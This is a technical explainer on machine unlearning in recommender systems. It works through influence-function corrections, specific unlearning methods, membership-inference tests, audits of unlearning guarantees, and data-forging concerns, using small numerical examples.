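### The second-order correction

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the total loss, a sum with one term for each training example. The gradient of a loss lists its slope with respect to each parameter and points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest. At the minimum, θ₀, the gradients of all the terms add up to zero, although the individual gradients are generally not zero.

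Deleting the forget set S takes away its share of the pull. Let g_S be the gradient of the deleted examples' losses, added together and measured at θ₀. The total was zero, so the gradient of the retained losses at θ₀ is −g_S, and θ₀ is no longer a minimum. To find the new minimum, the operator needs to know how fast the slopes change as the parameters move. The Hessian H is the table of these rates of change, or curvatures. After a small move Δ, the gradient of the retained losses is about

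−g_S + HΔ,

which is zero when

Δ = H⁻¹g_S.

The corrected parameters are therefore θ₀ + H⁻¹g_S. Statisticians call this kind of estimate an influence function. Strictly, H should be the curvature of the retained losses, but many methods use the curvature of the full-data loss because the two barely differ when S is small.

The mean of a few numbers shows how this works, because a mean also minimises a loss, which is half the sum of the squared distances from θ to each number. For 1, 2, 3 and 10, the minimum is at θ = 4. Each term's gradient is θ minus the number, so the gradients at 4 are 3, 2, 1 and −6, which add up to zero. The four terms each have a curvature of 1, so H is 4.

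To remove the 10, g_S is −6. Dividing it by the curvature of all four numbers, which is 4, gives a correction of −1.5 and lowers the estimate from 4 to 2.5. Dividing by the curvature of the three retained numbers, which is 3, gives a correction of −2 and an estimate of 2, the true mean of 1, 2 and 3. This second estimate is exact because the slope of this loss changes at a constant rate. The slope of a recommendation model's loss does not, so even the retained-data curvature gives only an approximation.

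The sign of the update is easy to get wrong. Training lowered the losses of the deleted examples, so forgetting them should raise those losses again, which requires moving along +g_S. *Obliviate*, a method from 2026, has a minus sign in its main theorem, although the theorem's proof gives Δ = +H⁻¹g_S. With a minus sign, removing the 10 would move the mean from 4 to 5.5, closer to the deleted value.

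The minus sign also appears in the paper's practical update formula and in its error bound, but the proof of the bound works only with a plus sign. The code may still be correct. If it isn't, a later stage of the method would partly hide the mistake because it directly trains the model to give deleted items lower scores.

### Large forget sets

The estimate gets worse as the forget set grows. The table removes more and more numbers from the same four.

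| Removed | Estimate, full-data curvature | Estimate, retained-data curvature | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 10 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2, 3 and 10 | 3.25 | 1 | 1 |

With full-data curvature, the correction covers 75%, 50% and then 25% of the distance from 4 to the true mean. In this example, those are also the shares of the data that remain. Removing one number from a million would leave a negligible error.

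A recommendation model may be trained on a million interactions, but each embedding depends directly on only a few of them. In matrix factorisation, the curvature of the loss with respect to an item's embedding comes from the training examples that involve that item, plus the regularisation term. A typical Gowalla item has about 25 interactions, so deleting one might remove around 4% of that curvature. A user who deletes half of a long history removes about half of the curvature for their own embedding, even if those interactions are a tiny part of the data set.

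*Obliviate* puts a limit on this error. Let μ be the smallest curvature of the retained losses in any direction, and δ the largest curvature of the deleted losses. Using the full-data Hessian then adds an error of at most

δ/(μ(μ − δ)) × ‖g_S‖,

provided that δ is smaller than μ. When the 10 is removed, μ is 3 and δ is 1, so the limit is 1, twice the actual error of 0.5. When the 3 goes too, both are 2 and the bound no longer applies. A second error arises because slopes do not change at a constant rate, and its limit grows with the square of the correction. Doubling the size of the correction can therefore quadruple that part of the error.

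### Avoiding the full Hessian

A model sized for the Gowalla dataset, with about 4.5 million parameters, has a Hessian with roughly 20 trillion entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take about 80 terabytes, and inverting the matrix would be harder still. The following methods each avoid this differently.

*Forgetting Fast in Recommender Systems* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2022) presents AltEraser, which divides the problem into small pieces. It starts from the old model and keeps all the item embeddings fixed while it updates the user embeddings one at a time or in small batches. For each user, it applies second-order steps that lower the loss on the retain set. The Hessian for each user is small, with only 4,096 entries for an embedding of 64 numbers. AltEraser then fixes the user embeddings and updates the item embeddings in the same way. The first round covers only the users and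 items in the forget set, and later rounds cover all users and items.

This is the same alternation as in ALS, but it also works for neural models, which have no formula for the best embedding. The repeated rounds correct errors that a single step would leave, but they make AltEraser slower than a one-step correction because AltEraser has to go through the retain set at least once.

An ordinary warm start also minimises the loss on the retain set, but it forgets slowly. Liu and colleagues explain that it processes the data in small batches, most of which are the same as before the deletion, so the model needs many steps before the missing data make a difference. When they used a standard first-order optimiser, which uses slopes but not curvature, in AltEraser's alternating scheme, most of the gain in speed disappeared.

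In the neural model used in the experiments, AltEraser updates the user and item embeddings but not the prediction layer that combines them, which keeps the values it learned from the full data. Liu and colleagues found that updating the embeddings gave the method enough flexibility to unlearn interactions, and they note that an extra step could update the other parameters too. Without that step, the prediction layer can still retain some of Ana's influence.

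IFRU, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps the correction in one piece but never writes out the Hessian. It needs only the product Ht for a trial correction t, which describes how the gradient changes when the parameters move in the direction of t. Software can calculate this product at a cost similar to that of a few ordinary gradients. IFRU then adjusts t to minimise

½tᵀHt − tᵀg_S.

At the minimum, Ht equals g_S, so t is the correction. For the mean without the 10, the expression is 2t² + 6t, which is smallest at t = −1.5, as before. For matrix factorisation on a set of book ratings, this took 0.014 seconds, compared with 51 seconds using an explicitly calculated Hessian.

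IFRU also scores how much the deletion is likely to affect each embedding, and corrects only the embeddings with the highest scores. Suppose a user with five interactions deletes one, and the item involved had three interactions. The user's score is 1/5 and the item's is 1/3. Another user of that item, with four interactions of their own, gets 1/3 × 1/4, or 1/12.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues corrected only the parameters for users and items named in the deleted records, leaving at least five sixths of the model's parameters unchanged. Accuracy hardly changed. But accuracy across all users is not very sensitive to traces of deleted records in a few embeddings, so the result is stronger evidence that the method preserves accuracy than that it fully removes the records' influence.

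SCIF narrows the correction much further, to only the embeddings of the users who ask for deletion. This choice is based on an experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Selective and Collaborative Influence Function for Efficient Recommendation Unlearning*. They removed up to 10% of the users from MovieLens-1M, retrained the models, and compared the parameters before and after. The deleted users' embeddings changed a lot, while the rest of the model barely changed.

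This choice leaves the problem from the three-film example unsolved. SCIF would correct Ana's embedding but leave the western's where her click had moved it, so Ben would still be recommended the western. If Ana closes her account, the operator can delete her embedding without any calculation, so SCIF is unnecessary. The retraining experiment does not rule out such traces, because its similarity measure reduces a whole table of embeddings to one number, which could hide a large change to a few obscure items.

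*Obliviate* replaces the Hessian with values already computed during training. The Adam optimiser keeps a running average v of each parameter's squared gradients. The method divides each parameter's entry in g_S by the sum of √v and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This takes almost no computation, and because √v is never negative, negative curvature cannot reverse the correction's direction.

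√v measures the typical size of a gradient, not curvature. If Adam processed the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 one at a time and settled near 4, v would be about (9 + 4 + 1 + 36)/4 = 12.5. The correction for removing the 10 would be −6/3.54, or −1.7, which is close to the correct −2. If all four numbers were multiplied by 100, the right correction would be −200, but Adam's would still be −1.7, because the gradient and √v would both grow by the same factor.

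According to the paper, a single step size can correct for the difference in scale. This works only if the ratio of curvature to √v is about the same for most parameters, which the paper assumes. Dividing each parameter separately also ignores how user and item embeddings depend on each other.

### Influence that travels through the graph

The derivation assumed that deleting some examples does not change the losses of the others. That holds for matrix factorisation trained on ratings, but not for a graph model such as LightGCN. In a graph model, deleting a click also changes the graph, which changes the predictions for some retained clicks. This effect is called spillover influence.

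Zhang and colleagues add a second gradient to account for this. For each retained interaction whose prediction changes, they take its loss on the old network and subtract its loss on the new one. The gradient of these differences, g_spill, joins the gradient of the deleted losses:

Δ = H⁻¹(g_S + g_spill).

On two data sets, unlearning without g_spill gave LightGCN much less of the accuracy improvement that retraining without the bad data would have brought.

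The method must identify which retained predictions change. For a model with one layer, Zhang and colleagues count only interactions that involve a user or item in the forget set. With LightGCN's weights, this rule misses some affected predictions. When Ana deletes the western, her number of interactions falls from two to one, and her weight in the thriller's embedding rises from 1/√(2·2) = 0.5 to 1/√(1·2) = 0.71. The prediction for Ben's click on the thriller therefore changes, although neither Ben nor the thriller appears in the deleted record. In a network with more layers, the change spreads further.

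### When training stopped early

The derivation also assumed that training had reached a minimum, but operators often stop earlier to save time or to keep the model from fitting the training data too closely. The total gradient g is then not zero, and the correction has to account for it:

Δ = H⁻¹(g_S − g).

Suppose training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 had stopped at 4.4 instead of at their mean, 4. The total gradient there is 1.6, to which the 10 contributes −5.6. With the retained-data curvature of 3, the correction for removing the 10 is (−5.6 − 1.6)/3 = −2.4, which gives 2, the mean of the retained values. Leaving the total gradient out of the correction would give 2.53.

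SCIF includes such a term, and its derivation gives the minus sign, but the final formula of Li and colleagues has a plus. With a plus, the estimate would be 3.07, worse than with no term. The gradient is zero at a local minimum as well as a global one, so g cannot make up for the gap between them, which is the purpose Li and colleagues give for it. AltEraser does not need a separate term, because it calculates the gradient of the retained losses directly. IFRU assumes that errors from incomplete training are small enough to ignore.

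It is also unclear whether the operator should want this term, because it moves the model towards a full minimum, whereas a retrained model would stop early for the same reasons as the original. In the example, retraining might stop at 2.3. A correction that reached 2 would remove the influence of the 10, but it would also continue training past the point where the operator had chosen to stop.

### Replacing the deleted rating

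Li and colleagues argue that simply removing an interaction damages the connections between users and items, so SCIF replaces the deleted rating with the average of the user's remaining ratings, or with the item's average if the user has none left. Its target model therefore differs slightly from the one retraining would produce. To compute the correction, SCIF subtracts the replacement rating's gradient from the deleted rating's gradient and multiplies the result by H⁻¹.

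In their tests, replacing the deleted rating with the average of the user's remaining ratings gave better recommendations than the plain influence function, but the substitute can mislead the model. Suppose Ana gave two films five stars and a western one star, then asks the operator to remove her rating of the western. SCIF replaces it with a five, so the model is trained as if she loved the film. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the substitution may have adverse effects. If the data are only clicks, each recorded as 1, the average of the remaining clicks is 1 as well. The gradients for the deleted click and its substitute then cancel, so the model does not change, except through any term for unfinished training.

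### Lowering the rank of deleted items

Another group of methods trains the model to give deleted items lower scores. *RRL* (You, Xu and colleagues) introduces recommendation reverse learning, which reverses the BPR objective described earlier. It pushes the deleted item below items the user has not seen, whereas BPR raises a clicked item above them.

A single reversed step does not exactly undo the original one. Ana's click moved the western's embedding by 0.1 when s, one minus the current probability, was 0.5. After that step s is about 0.45, so the reversed step moves the western back by only 0.09. Real training would use the click many times, and the right number of reversed steps is unknown.

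The reversed objective also has no minimum, so continuing to follow it would push the deleted item ever lower and distort other recommendations. RRL therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the old parameters θ₀:

(θ − θ₀)ᵀF(θ − θ₀).

RRL uses the Fisher information matrix F, which it estimates from gradients, in place of the curvature. The penalty increases with how much a change would disturb what the model learned from the rest of the data.

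This penalty links RRL to the second-order correction. The loss on the retain set equals the loss on all the data minus the loss on the forget set, and near θ₀ a quadratic curve approximates the first of these. For the mean without the 10, that gives

2(θ − 4)² − ½(θ − 10)²,

which is smallest at 2, the true answer. A real model does less well, because F is only an estimate of the curvature and RRL takes just a few steps.

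*Obliviate* also lowers the scores of deleted items, in a calibration stage after its Adam-based correction. It uses a different loss, which is bounded below. The table compares how strongly each objective pushes on the gap between the deleted item's score and an unseen item's score, ignoring the penalties and weights.

| Deleted item's score minus unseen item's score | RRL | *Obliviate* |
|---|---|---|
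| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

RRL pushes an item down hardest after it has already fallen, so only the penalty or an early stop keeps RRL from pushing it too far. In the calibration stage, by contrast, the push weakens as the item falls.

Neither objective matches what retraining would do. Without the click, BPR training treats the western as a film Ana has not seen, so it sometimes compares the western with the thriller and pushes the western below it. Some demotion is therefore right, and a method that removes only the deleted click's own pairs misses it. But retraining gives no reason to rank the western below other films Ana has not seen.

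The calibration stage has two further terms, one that keeps the correction small and one that keeps the model's scores for a random tenth of the retained interactions close to the original model's scores. The second term protects utility, but the original model also learned from the deleted data. If Ana's click raised Ben's score for the thriller, this term helps preserve the increase.

### Forgetting an item in a session

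Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Approximate Unlearning for Session-based Recommendation*, deal with models that predict the next item from the earlier ones in a visit. Suppose someone watched the thriller, the western and the musical, in that order, and then deletes the western. Their method, CAU, combines three losses:

- The forgetting loss lowers the probability that the model gives the western after the thriller.
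- The retention loss raises the probability of the musical after the thriller, since the musical is now the next film in the session.
- The consistency loss keeps all the probabilities after the thriller close to those of the old model.

The first and third losses conflict because the old model gives the western a high probability. The forgetting loss also has no lower limit, so minimizing it unchecked could ruin the model. At each step, CAU chooses weights for the three gradients that add up to one and make their weighted sum as short as possible. Unless that sum is zero, a small step in the opposite direction lowers all three losses, or at least raises none.

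With this rule alone, CAU would never change the model. The new model starts out identical to the old one, so the consistency loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Giving that loss all the weight makes the weighted sum of the gradients zero, which produces no update. An implementation therefore needs an additional constraint, such as a minimum weight for the forgetting loss. Even then, the final model reflects a balance among the three losses and is not necessarily close to a retrained model.

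The losses also treat the western only as an item to predict. During training, the model used it to predict the musical too, and none of the three losses directly removes what the model learned from that.

The "curriculum" in the title is the order of the deletions, from easy to hard. Yang and colleagues measure difficulty by how well the gradient for forgetting an item aligns with the gradients for retaining the rest, and by how close the item's embedding is to the model's representation of the session. CAU can follow the ranking strictly, or draw examples at random with easier ones more likely at the start.

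The order of the updates matters because each one starts from the result of the last. Retraining doesn't depend on this order, since its data never includes the deleted examples. If two orders lead to clearly different models, those models can't both be close to the same retrained model.

### A correction on top of a frozen model

*Obliviate* stores its correction in an adapter, just as some language-model recommenders store what they learn from clicks. It calculates a change to each embedding table, keeps only the strongest patterns in that change, and writes them as the product of two narrow matrices, ABᵀ. For a table of Gowalla's 40,981 items with 64 numbers per item, an adapter that keeps four patterns has about 164,000 numbers, compared with 2.6 million in the table.

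The paper argues that a few patterns are enough because a deletion directly affects only the embeddings of the users and items involved. This is a good argument for a small request, but with many users, each embedding can change in a different direction, and four patterns may not capture all the changes. In the paper's tests, a fifth of the users had data deleted, which is about 1,200 people on MovieLens-1M. The operator can check how much is lost, because the calculation that finds the patterns also gives the size of those it drops.

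The original table W stays frozen under the adapter, and the service uses W + ABᵀ. Anyone with access to the files can switch off the adapter and get back the model that learned from Ana's click. The paper presents this reversibility as an advantage, but it is a serious weakness for deletion, because the click's influence is gone from the recommendations but remains in the stored parameters.

The operator can fix this by adding the adapter to the table, saving the result, and deleting the old table and the adapter. Old checkpoints need to be deleted too. Adam's running averages also reflect the deleted data, but they are harder to delete because the method needs them for the next request.

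### Resetting, adding noise and fine-tuning

Some general methods do not estimate the effect of particular data. A reset replaces part of the model with fresh random values and retrains that part on the retain set. In a recommender, the operator could reset the embeddings of Ana and the western, but the western's new embedding would depend on the embeddings of its other viewers, which may still reflect Ana's click. Adding random noise to the parameters can hide a remaining trace if the noise is large enough. Ana's click shifted the western's embedding by 0.1, to (0.3, 0.1), so noise of about 0.01 would hide very little, and noise of about 1 would make the embedding useless. In their review of earlier work, Zhang and colleagues mention a different use of noise, which is to create artificial training data that make the model perform badly on a class it should forget. Fine-tuning on the retain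 set is a warm start, which relies on new updates to gradually remove the old influence. Operators often combine these methods, for example by fine-tuning after a reset or after adding noise, to recover some of the lost quality.

### Models with more than one minimum

The second-order correction works best when the loss has a single lowest point and positive curvature in every direction. SCIF and IFRU assume positive curvature everywhere, while *Obliviate* assumes it only near the trained model. Even that weaker assumption fails for matrix factorisation and LightGCN. Rotating all the embeddings together changes no score, so the loss is flat along those rotations and the Hessian has no inverse. The usual L2 penalty does not help, because a rotation does not change the length of an embedding.

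These flat directions cause few problems. Rotation does not change the deleted losses either, so g_S has no component in those directions and no correction is needed. Nearly flat directions are a bigger problem because the correction divides the gradient by the curvature. A gradient of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.01 give a correction of 10, far beyond the range in which the approximation holds.

A common remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for losses that are not bowl-shaped. With a constant of 0.1, the correction in the almost flat direction falls from 10 to 0.91. In a direction with a curvature of 4 and a gradient of −6, it barely changes, from −1.5 to −1.46. Damping therefore keeps the model stable, but it may leave some influence in directions that the data barely constrain, such as those that only a few interactions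 determine.

Negative curvature is worse because it reverses the correction. If training stopped at a point where the curvature is −1, a deleted gradient of 1 gives a correction of −1, and the update makes the model fit the deleted data better. Enough damping restores the right direction, but the step size then depends on the damping constant the operator chose.

Even a perfect local correction finds only the minimum nearest to the old model, and retraining may reach a different one. Liu and colleagues retrained a model twice on the same retained MovieLens-1M data from the same starting values, changing only the random seed for training. For the users who had requested deletion, the two models' top-ten lists had an average overlap of 0.64, where 1 means identical rankings. A corrected model can therefore differ from a retrained one even if it has removed the deleted data's influence. As with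 Unlearn-ALS, the old parameters may also have determined which minimum the corrected model reached, and the second-order correction cannot detect that.

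## How can anyone tell how much influence remains?

The obvious way to test a corrected model is to retrain once without the forget set and measure how much the two models differ. An operator that already has the retrained model could use it instead, so this comparison is useful for judging a method in advance, not for checking every deletion.

### Distance to a retrained model

Comparing parameters directly works badly for embeddings. In the three-film example, rotating every embedding by 90 degrees changes Ana's from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the western's from (0.3, 0.1) to (−0.1, 0.3). All the scores stay the same, including her 0.3 for the western, but her old and new embeddings are 1.41 apart. Two retraining runs can differ like this by chance.

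Comparing recommendations avoids the rotation problem, but training is still random. When Liu and colleagues retrained two models, their top-ten lists overlapped by only 0.64. Lubitzsch and colleagues consider a large distance from one retrained model inconclusive, because the corrected model may match another equally valid one.

A small distance between the corrected model and a retrained one is a sign of success only if the uncorrected model is farther away. Suppose the recommendation lists of two retrained models overlap by 0.64. If the uncorrected model's lists overlap with a retrained model's by 0.50, and the corrected model's by 0.63, the correction has closed nearly the whole gap. But if the uncorrected model had also reached 0.64, a method that did nothing would have passed. The uncorrected model is likely to score that high when only one user in a million leaves. An average over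 all users can also hide remaining influence on a few lists, so it makes sense to look separately at people who share obscure items with the deleted user.

### Membership inference on recommenders

Membership inference is an attempt to determine from a model whether its training data included a given user or interaction. It usually works because models fit their training data better than other data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes user-level attacks, which target a whole history, from interaction-level attacks, which target a single click. A single click is harder to detect because the user's other clicks also affect the score.

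*Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2021) introduced the user-level attack. The attacker trains a shadow recommender, a stand-in for the target model, on data they know. They then train a classifier to recognise members by comparing users inside and outside that data, and apply the classifier to the target.

One common sign that a user's data still influences a model is that their recommendations closely resemble their history. He, Chen and colleagues warn that this sign can mislead. Two people with similar histories may get similar lists even if the model learned from only one of them, and popular items appear in many lists anyway. A model retrained without a user's data may therefore still seem to be influenced by it if the user's tastes are common.

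*CURE4Rec* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows why the test needs a retrained model as a control. Its classifier receives a user's embedding and the average embedding of the items that user chose. For users in the forget set, it scored 0.72 to 0.76 on the original models and about 0.54 to 0.56 on retrained models, although the target for complete unlearning was 0.5. The retrained models had never seen those users' data, so the excess over 0.5 cannot be residual influence. An unlearned model should therefore match the retrained score rather than 0.5.

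This test also needs the departed user's embedding. If the operator has deleted Ana's embedding, there is nothing to classify, even though the western's embedding may still reflect her click.

### A stronger test for single clicks

The strongest published interaction-level test appears to be RecLiRA, which He, Gu and Chen (2025), in *RecPS*, designed for model owners who want to measure their users' privacy risk. It works as follows:

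1. The tester trains about 500 shadow models, each on a random half of the interactions. Any given click is then in the training data of about 250 models and missing from the other 250.
2. For a user and an item, a model gives a probability p of an interaction. The tester calculates q = |2p − 1|, which measures how far p is from an even chance, and then φ = log(q/(1 − q)).
3. The tester collects φ for about 30 interactions that were not in a model's training data and fits a normal distribution to these values.
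4. For the click in question, the tester finds the share of that distribution below the click's φ. If the share is above a threshold, the tester guesses that the model trained on the click.

Suppose φ averages −1 for clicks left out of training, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the model gives Ana's click on the western a probability of 0.95, then q is 0.9 and φ is 2.2, higher than for 98% of left-out clicks. That suggests the model trained on her click. If the probability is 0.6, φ is −1.4, higher than for only 40% of left-out clicks, which doesn't suggest that the model trained on it.

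He, Gu and Chen tested RecLiRA on LightGCN and a neural recommender, using film, music and beauty-product data. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a training click above a left-out one, was above 0.9 in every case and about 0.99 for music and beauty products. The privacy score for a click is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the true-alarm rate to the false-alarm rate. Averaged over each user's clicks, the score ranged from 4.06 to 4.97, or ratios of about 58 to 144.

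Those ratios are probably too high, because the tester picks the best threshold for each click after seeing which models trained on it. The score also cannot exceed ln 250, or about 5.5, because with 250 models that did not train on a click, the smallest false-alarm rate above zero is 1 in 250.

The RecLiRA test takes a lot of computation. If training on half the data takes half as long, training 500 shadow models would take about 46 hours for a model that trains in 11 minutes, and 250 days for one that trains in a day, unless the operator trains them in parallel. The test also needs the model to output probabilities, so it does not apply to models such as ALS that give only ranking scores.

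A failed attack does not prove that the data's influence is gone, because a better attack may still detect it. An earlier interaction-level attack called MINER recognised about 15% of training clicks in its original tests, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. RecLiRA clearly outperformed an adapted version of MINER on the same models and data. An operator that relied on MINER could have concluded that deletion had worked when the attack was too weak to detect the remaining influence.

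RecLiRA can also miss remaining influence because it uses only the score for the deleted user and item. A correction could bring Ana's score for the western back to normal while leaving the western too high in Ben's list. An attacker who has copies of the model from before and after the deletion can learn more than one who has only the corrected model.

### Testing a claimed guarantee

An auditor who can run an operator's training and unlearning procedures can test a claimed value of ε, the number that limits how much an unlearned model may differ from a retrained one. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, set aside several batches of data and add a random half of them to the training data. They train the model, unlearn the added batches, and try to guess from the unlearned model which batches they had added. If unlearning is exact, the forgotten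 batches look no different from the unused ones, and about half of the guesses are right.

With two batches and δ = 0, the chance of a correct guess is at most

e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε)).

The exponent is 2ε because the auditor compares two unlearned models, each of which may differ from the retrained one by a factor of up to e^ε. An auditor who is right 90% of the time in the long run has shown that ε is at least 1.1. The actual calculation also allows for lucky guesses, so the lower bound holds with 95% confidence.

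Sarmasarkar and colleagues applied the test to an image classifier and a model of Shakespeare's text. On the images, several methods without a guarantee had lower bounds in the tens, and a guarantee at that level would mean almost nothing. A Hessian-based correction had a lower bound of 142.5. Its proof covers only bowl-shaped losses, and the classifier's loss is not bowl-shaped. SCIF and IFRU, the influence-function methods for recommenders, rest on a similar assumption, so they would be good candidates for this audit.

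The audit can disprove a guarantee but cannot confirm one. Sarmasarkar and colleagues set one certified method's ε as high as 100,000, which is too high to give any meaningful guarantee, and the audit still gave a lower bound of about zero. The bound also depends on the forget set. For the Hessian-based method, it fell from 142.5 to 10 when the forget set came from largely different image classes than the retain set. A guarantee should cover every forget set, so one bad result is enough to disprove it, but a good result on one forget set is little evidence about the others.

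For the methods without a guarantee, the audit used 50 training runs for calibration and 10 for evaluation. Sixty runs would take 11 hours for a recommender that trains in 11 minutes, so small companies could run such an audit. For a model that takes a day to train, it would be a major project.

### Does the customer still see alcohol?

Lubitzsch and colleagues avoid both distance and membership inference in ERASE and count recommendations instead. When customers ask a shop to forget a sensitive category of purchases, Sensitive@k is the share of those customers who still have at least one item from that category in their top k recommendations. RelItems@k compares the unlearned model with a retrained one:

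RelItems@k = Sensitive@k of the retrained model − Sensitive@k of the unlearned model.

Suppose 100 customers ask a shop to forget their alcohol purchases. A positive result means fewer of them see sensitive items than after retraining. The table also includes a shop that leaves its model unchanged and filters alcohol out of these customers' recommendations.

| | Customers still shown alcohol | Sensitive@20 | RelItems@20 |
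|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 30 | 0.30 | |
| Unlearned model | 10 | 0.10 | +0.20 |
| Old model with a filter | 0 | 0.00 | +0.30 |

The unlearned model scores better than the retrained model, and the filter scores best even though it removes nothing from the model. The retrained model can still recommend gin without using the deleted purchases, because other people who buy tonic water and limes also buy gin. An unlearned model that shows alcohol to only 10 customers has suppressed a recommendation that the retain set supports.

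This difference counts against the method under the definition of approximate unlearning. Suppose that, for one of these customers, alcohol appears in the list in 30% of runs with retraining and 10% with unlearning. With δ = 0, ε must be at least ln 3, or about 1.1, whereas equal rates would have been consistent with ε = 0.

A customer with an addiction may want suppression, so the score is useful for judging whether the service has become safer for that person. ERASE's measure of recommendation quality won't capture any loss caused by suppression, because the benchmark removes the sensitive items from these customers' test data. Even a RelItems@k of zero doesn't prove a match, since the two models could each recommend alcohol to 30 customers with none in common.

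For spam, ERASE measures recommendation quality instead. RelEff@k divides the unlearned model's NDCG@k by the retrained model's and subtracts one, so scores of 0.19 and 0.20 give −5%. This shows whether recommendations have recovered overall, but the product the spam promoted could still rank too high in some lists.

### How pushing an item down can reveal its deletion

Suppose Ana has watched ten westerns and asks the operator to forget one of them. The other nine still show that she likes westerns, so a retrained model might rank the deleted film 40th among 1,000 films outside her history. A method that lowers the scores of deleted items, such as *Obliviate*, might instead push it to 900th while similar westerns stay in the top 100. Anyone who can see her full ranking would then have good reason to suspect that she once watched the film.

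Someone who sees only her top 20 would find this harder to notice, though the repeated absence of one popular western could be a clue. RecLiRA might also detect it, because q depends only on how far the probability is from 0.5. Probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 give the same q, so a film with a very low probability can look like one the model trained on.

Scoring poor performance on the forget set as success encourages this mistake, as in the behavioural standard that Li and colleagues describe. A safer target is the range of ranks that the deleted item gets across several retrained models.

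### Can parameters prove that unlearning happened?

All these tests assume that the operator is honest about how it produced the model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can verify this from the parameters alone, because different data can produce the same parameters.

The argument relies on the fact that most models average the gradients of a small batch of examples at each training step. When a model is estimating a mean, a step on the numbers 2 and 10 pulls the estimate towards 6, and so does a step on 5 and 7. Someone who sees only the estimates before and after cannot tell which pair the step used.

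A dishonest operator could exploit this by replacing each logged training batch that contains the deleted record with one that has almost the same average gradient. Each step in the forged log would look plausible, and the log would end at the old, unchanged model, so the operator could claim to have retrained without doing so. Thudi and colleagues compare this to a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks. If a friend asks for a brick back, the builder can hand over an identical one from someone else and leave the castle as it is.

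They tested the idea on a small classifier of handwritten digits by sampling many alternative batches and keeping the best match. The error per step was below 0.0001, and about 0.000001 with suitably large batches. They also proved that forging gets easier as batches grow, because the averages of large random batches are nearly equal. They conclude that the only claim an operator can make that others can audit is that it ran a particular procedure. This applies to certified unlearning too, since a proof about a method is of little use if the operator never ran the method.

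The argument works against any definition that judges a single finished model, but it is weaker against Ginart and colleagues' definition of exact unlearning, which compares how likely two procedures are to produce each model. Thudi and colleagues respond that a forger could choose batches that make these probabilities match too. But the forger must know Ana's click to choose batches that imitate it, whereas retraining from scratch chooses batches without using her click.

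*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) questions how practical forging is. The researchers repeated training steps on several kinds of network to measure the differences that arise innocently, for example because hardware adds numbers in a different order. Existing forgeries often left errors several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who repeats a step and allows only for normal hardware noise would catch them. Suliman and colleagues also cite earlier work by Baluta and colleagues, who argue that a verifier with the original hardware and software should accept no error.

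*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why good forgeries are hard to find. It proves that as the tolerance t shrinks, the volume of data points whose gradient matches a target within t is at most roughly proportional to t^((d−r)/2). Here d is the number of values that describe a data point, and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing those values barely affects the gradient. With d = 10 and r = 2, making the tolerance ten times tighter makes the limit on that volume 10,000 times smaller. A forger would need very unusual data, which an auditor could look for.

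This result does not carry over directly to clicks, which are choices from a finite list and not points in a continuous space. An operator forging a recommender's log could replace Ana's click on the western with one from someone who has nearly the same embedding, since that click could have moved the western's embedding in nearly the same way. But with plain gradient steps in matrix factorisation, only Ana's own records change her embedding. A log in which it changes without them is clearly false, unless the operator has removed her embedding from the log too.

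Two proposals are meant to make unlearning easier to audit. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data, and adds defences against two known forging attacks. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) uses a statistical test on the model's outputs instead of a comparison with an unknown retrained model. This test is easier for an outsider to run, but it would not detect information that remains in the stored parameters without affecting the outputs.

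### What can an outsider check today?

A user can check that their history has disappeared and watch whether their recommendations change, but neither check shows much about the model. The operator may have added a filter without changing the model, and an unchanged recommendation may come from other people's data. The user also has no model retrained without their data to compare against.

Testers could plant a pattern in the training data and check whether it survives deletion. Suppose 50 test accounts each click on the same two obscure films, which nobody else has watched together. If the model then recommends one of the films to another account that clicks on the other, it has learned the link. The testers delete the 50 accounts and check again after the next update. If the link is still there, and nobody else has created it in the meantime, the operator has not removed the accounts'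 influence. If the link has gone, the operator may have unlearned it, or may have recognised the test and treated those accounts differently. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work showing that dishonest providers can cheat such tests. The fake clicks also distort other people's recommendations, so testers would need the operator's permission.

Outside researchers can examine published methods without inside access to any company. ERASE provides 150 trained models, 150 retrained ones and 769 unlearned ones, so anyone can try a new membership test on them without having to train them.

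An auditor with access to an operator's systems can check much more. The auditor can rebuild a count-based model, such as Schelter's item similarities, from the retain set and compare every number. A match shows that the model contains nothing from the deleted data. If the operator says it retrained a neural model, the auditor can confirm that training started from fresh random values, check the training data against the list of deletions, and repeat randomly chosen steps. For an approximate method, the auditor can run the whole procedure many times on test deletions and try to refute the claimed ε. In all three cases, the auditor still has to trust that the operator has disclosed all its data and every copy of the model.

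## How do the methods compare when tested side by side?

Developers of unlearning methods usually test them against a few rivals, on data and settings they choose themselves. Three studies allow a broader comparison, but their results on sharding seem to conflict. In CURE4Rec, a 2024 benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that retraining shards was about 4 to 11 times faster than retraining the whole model. *Obliviate* reports that sharding saved no time. In ERASE, Lubitzsch and colleagues left out sharded methods because they considered them too slow to be worth testing.

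The studies differ in what they delete and how.

| | CURE4Rec (2024) | *Obliviate* (2026) | ERASE (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sets and models | 3 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 9 and 9 |
| Task | Rank items from past choices | Rank items from past choices | The same, plus predicting the next item or the next basket |
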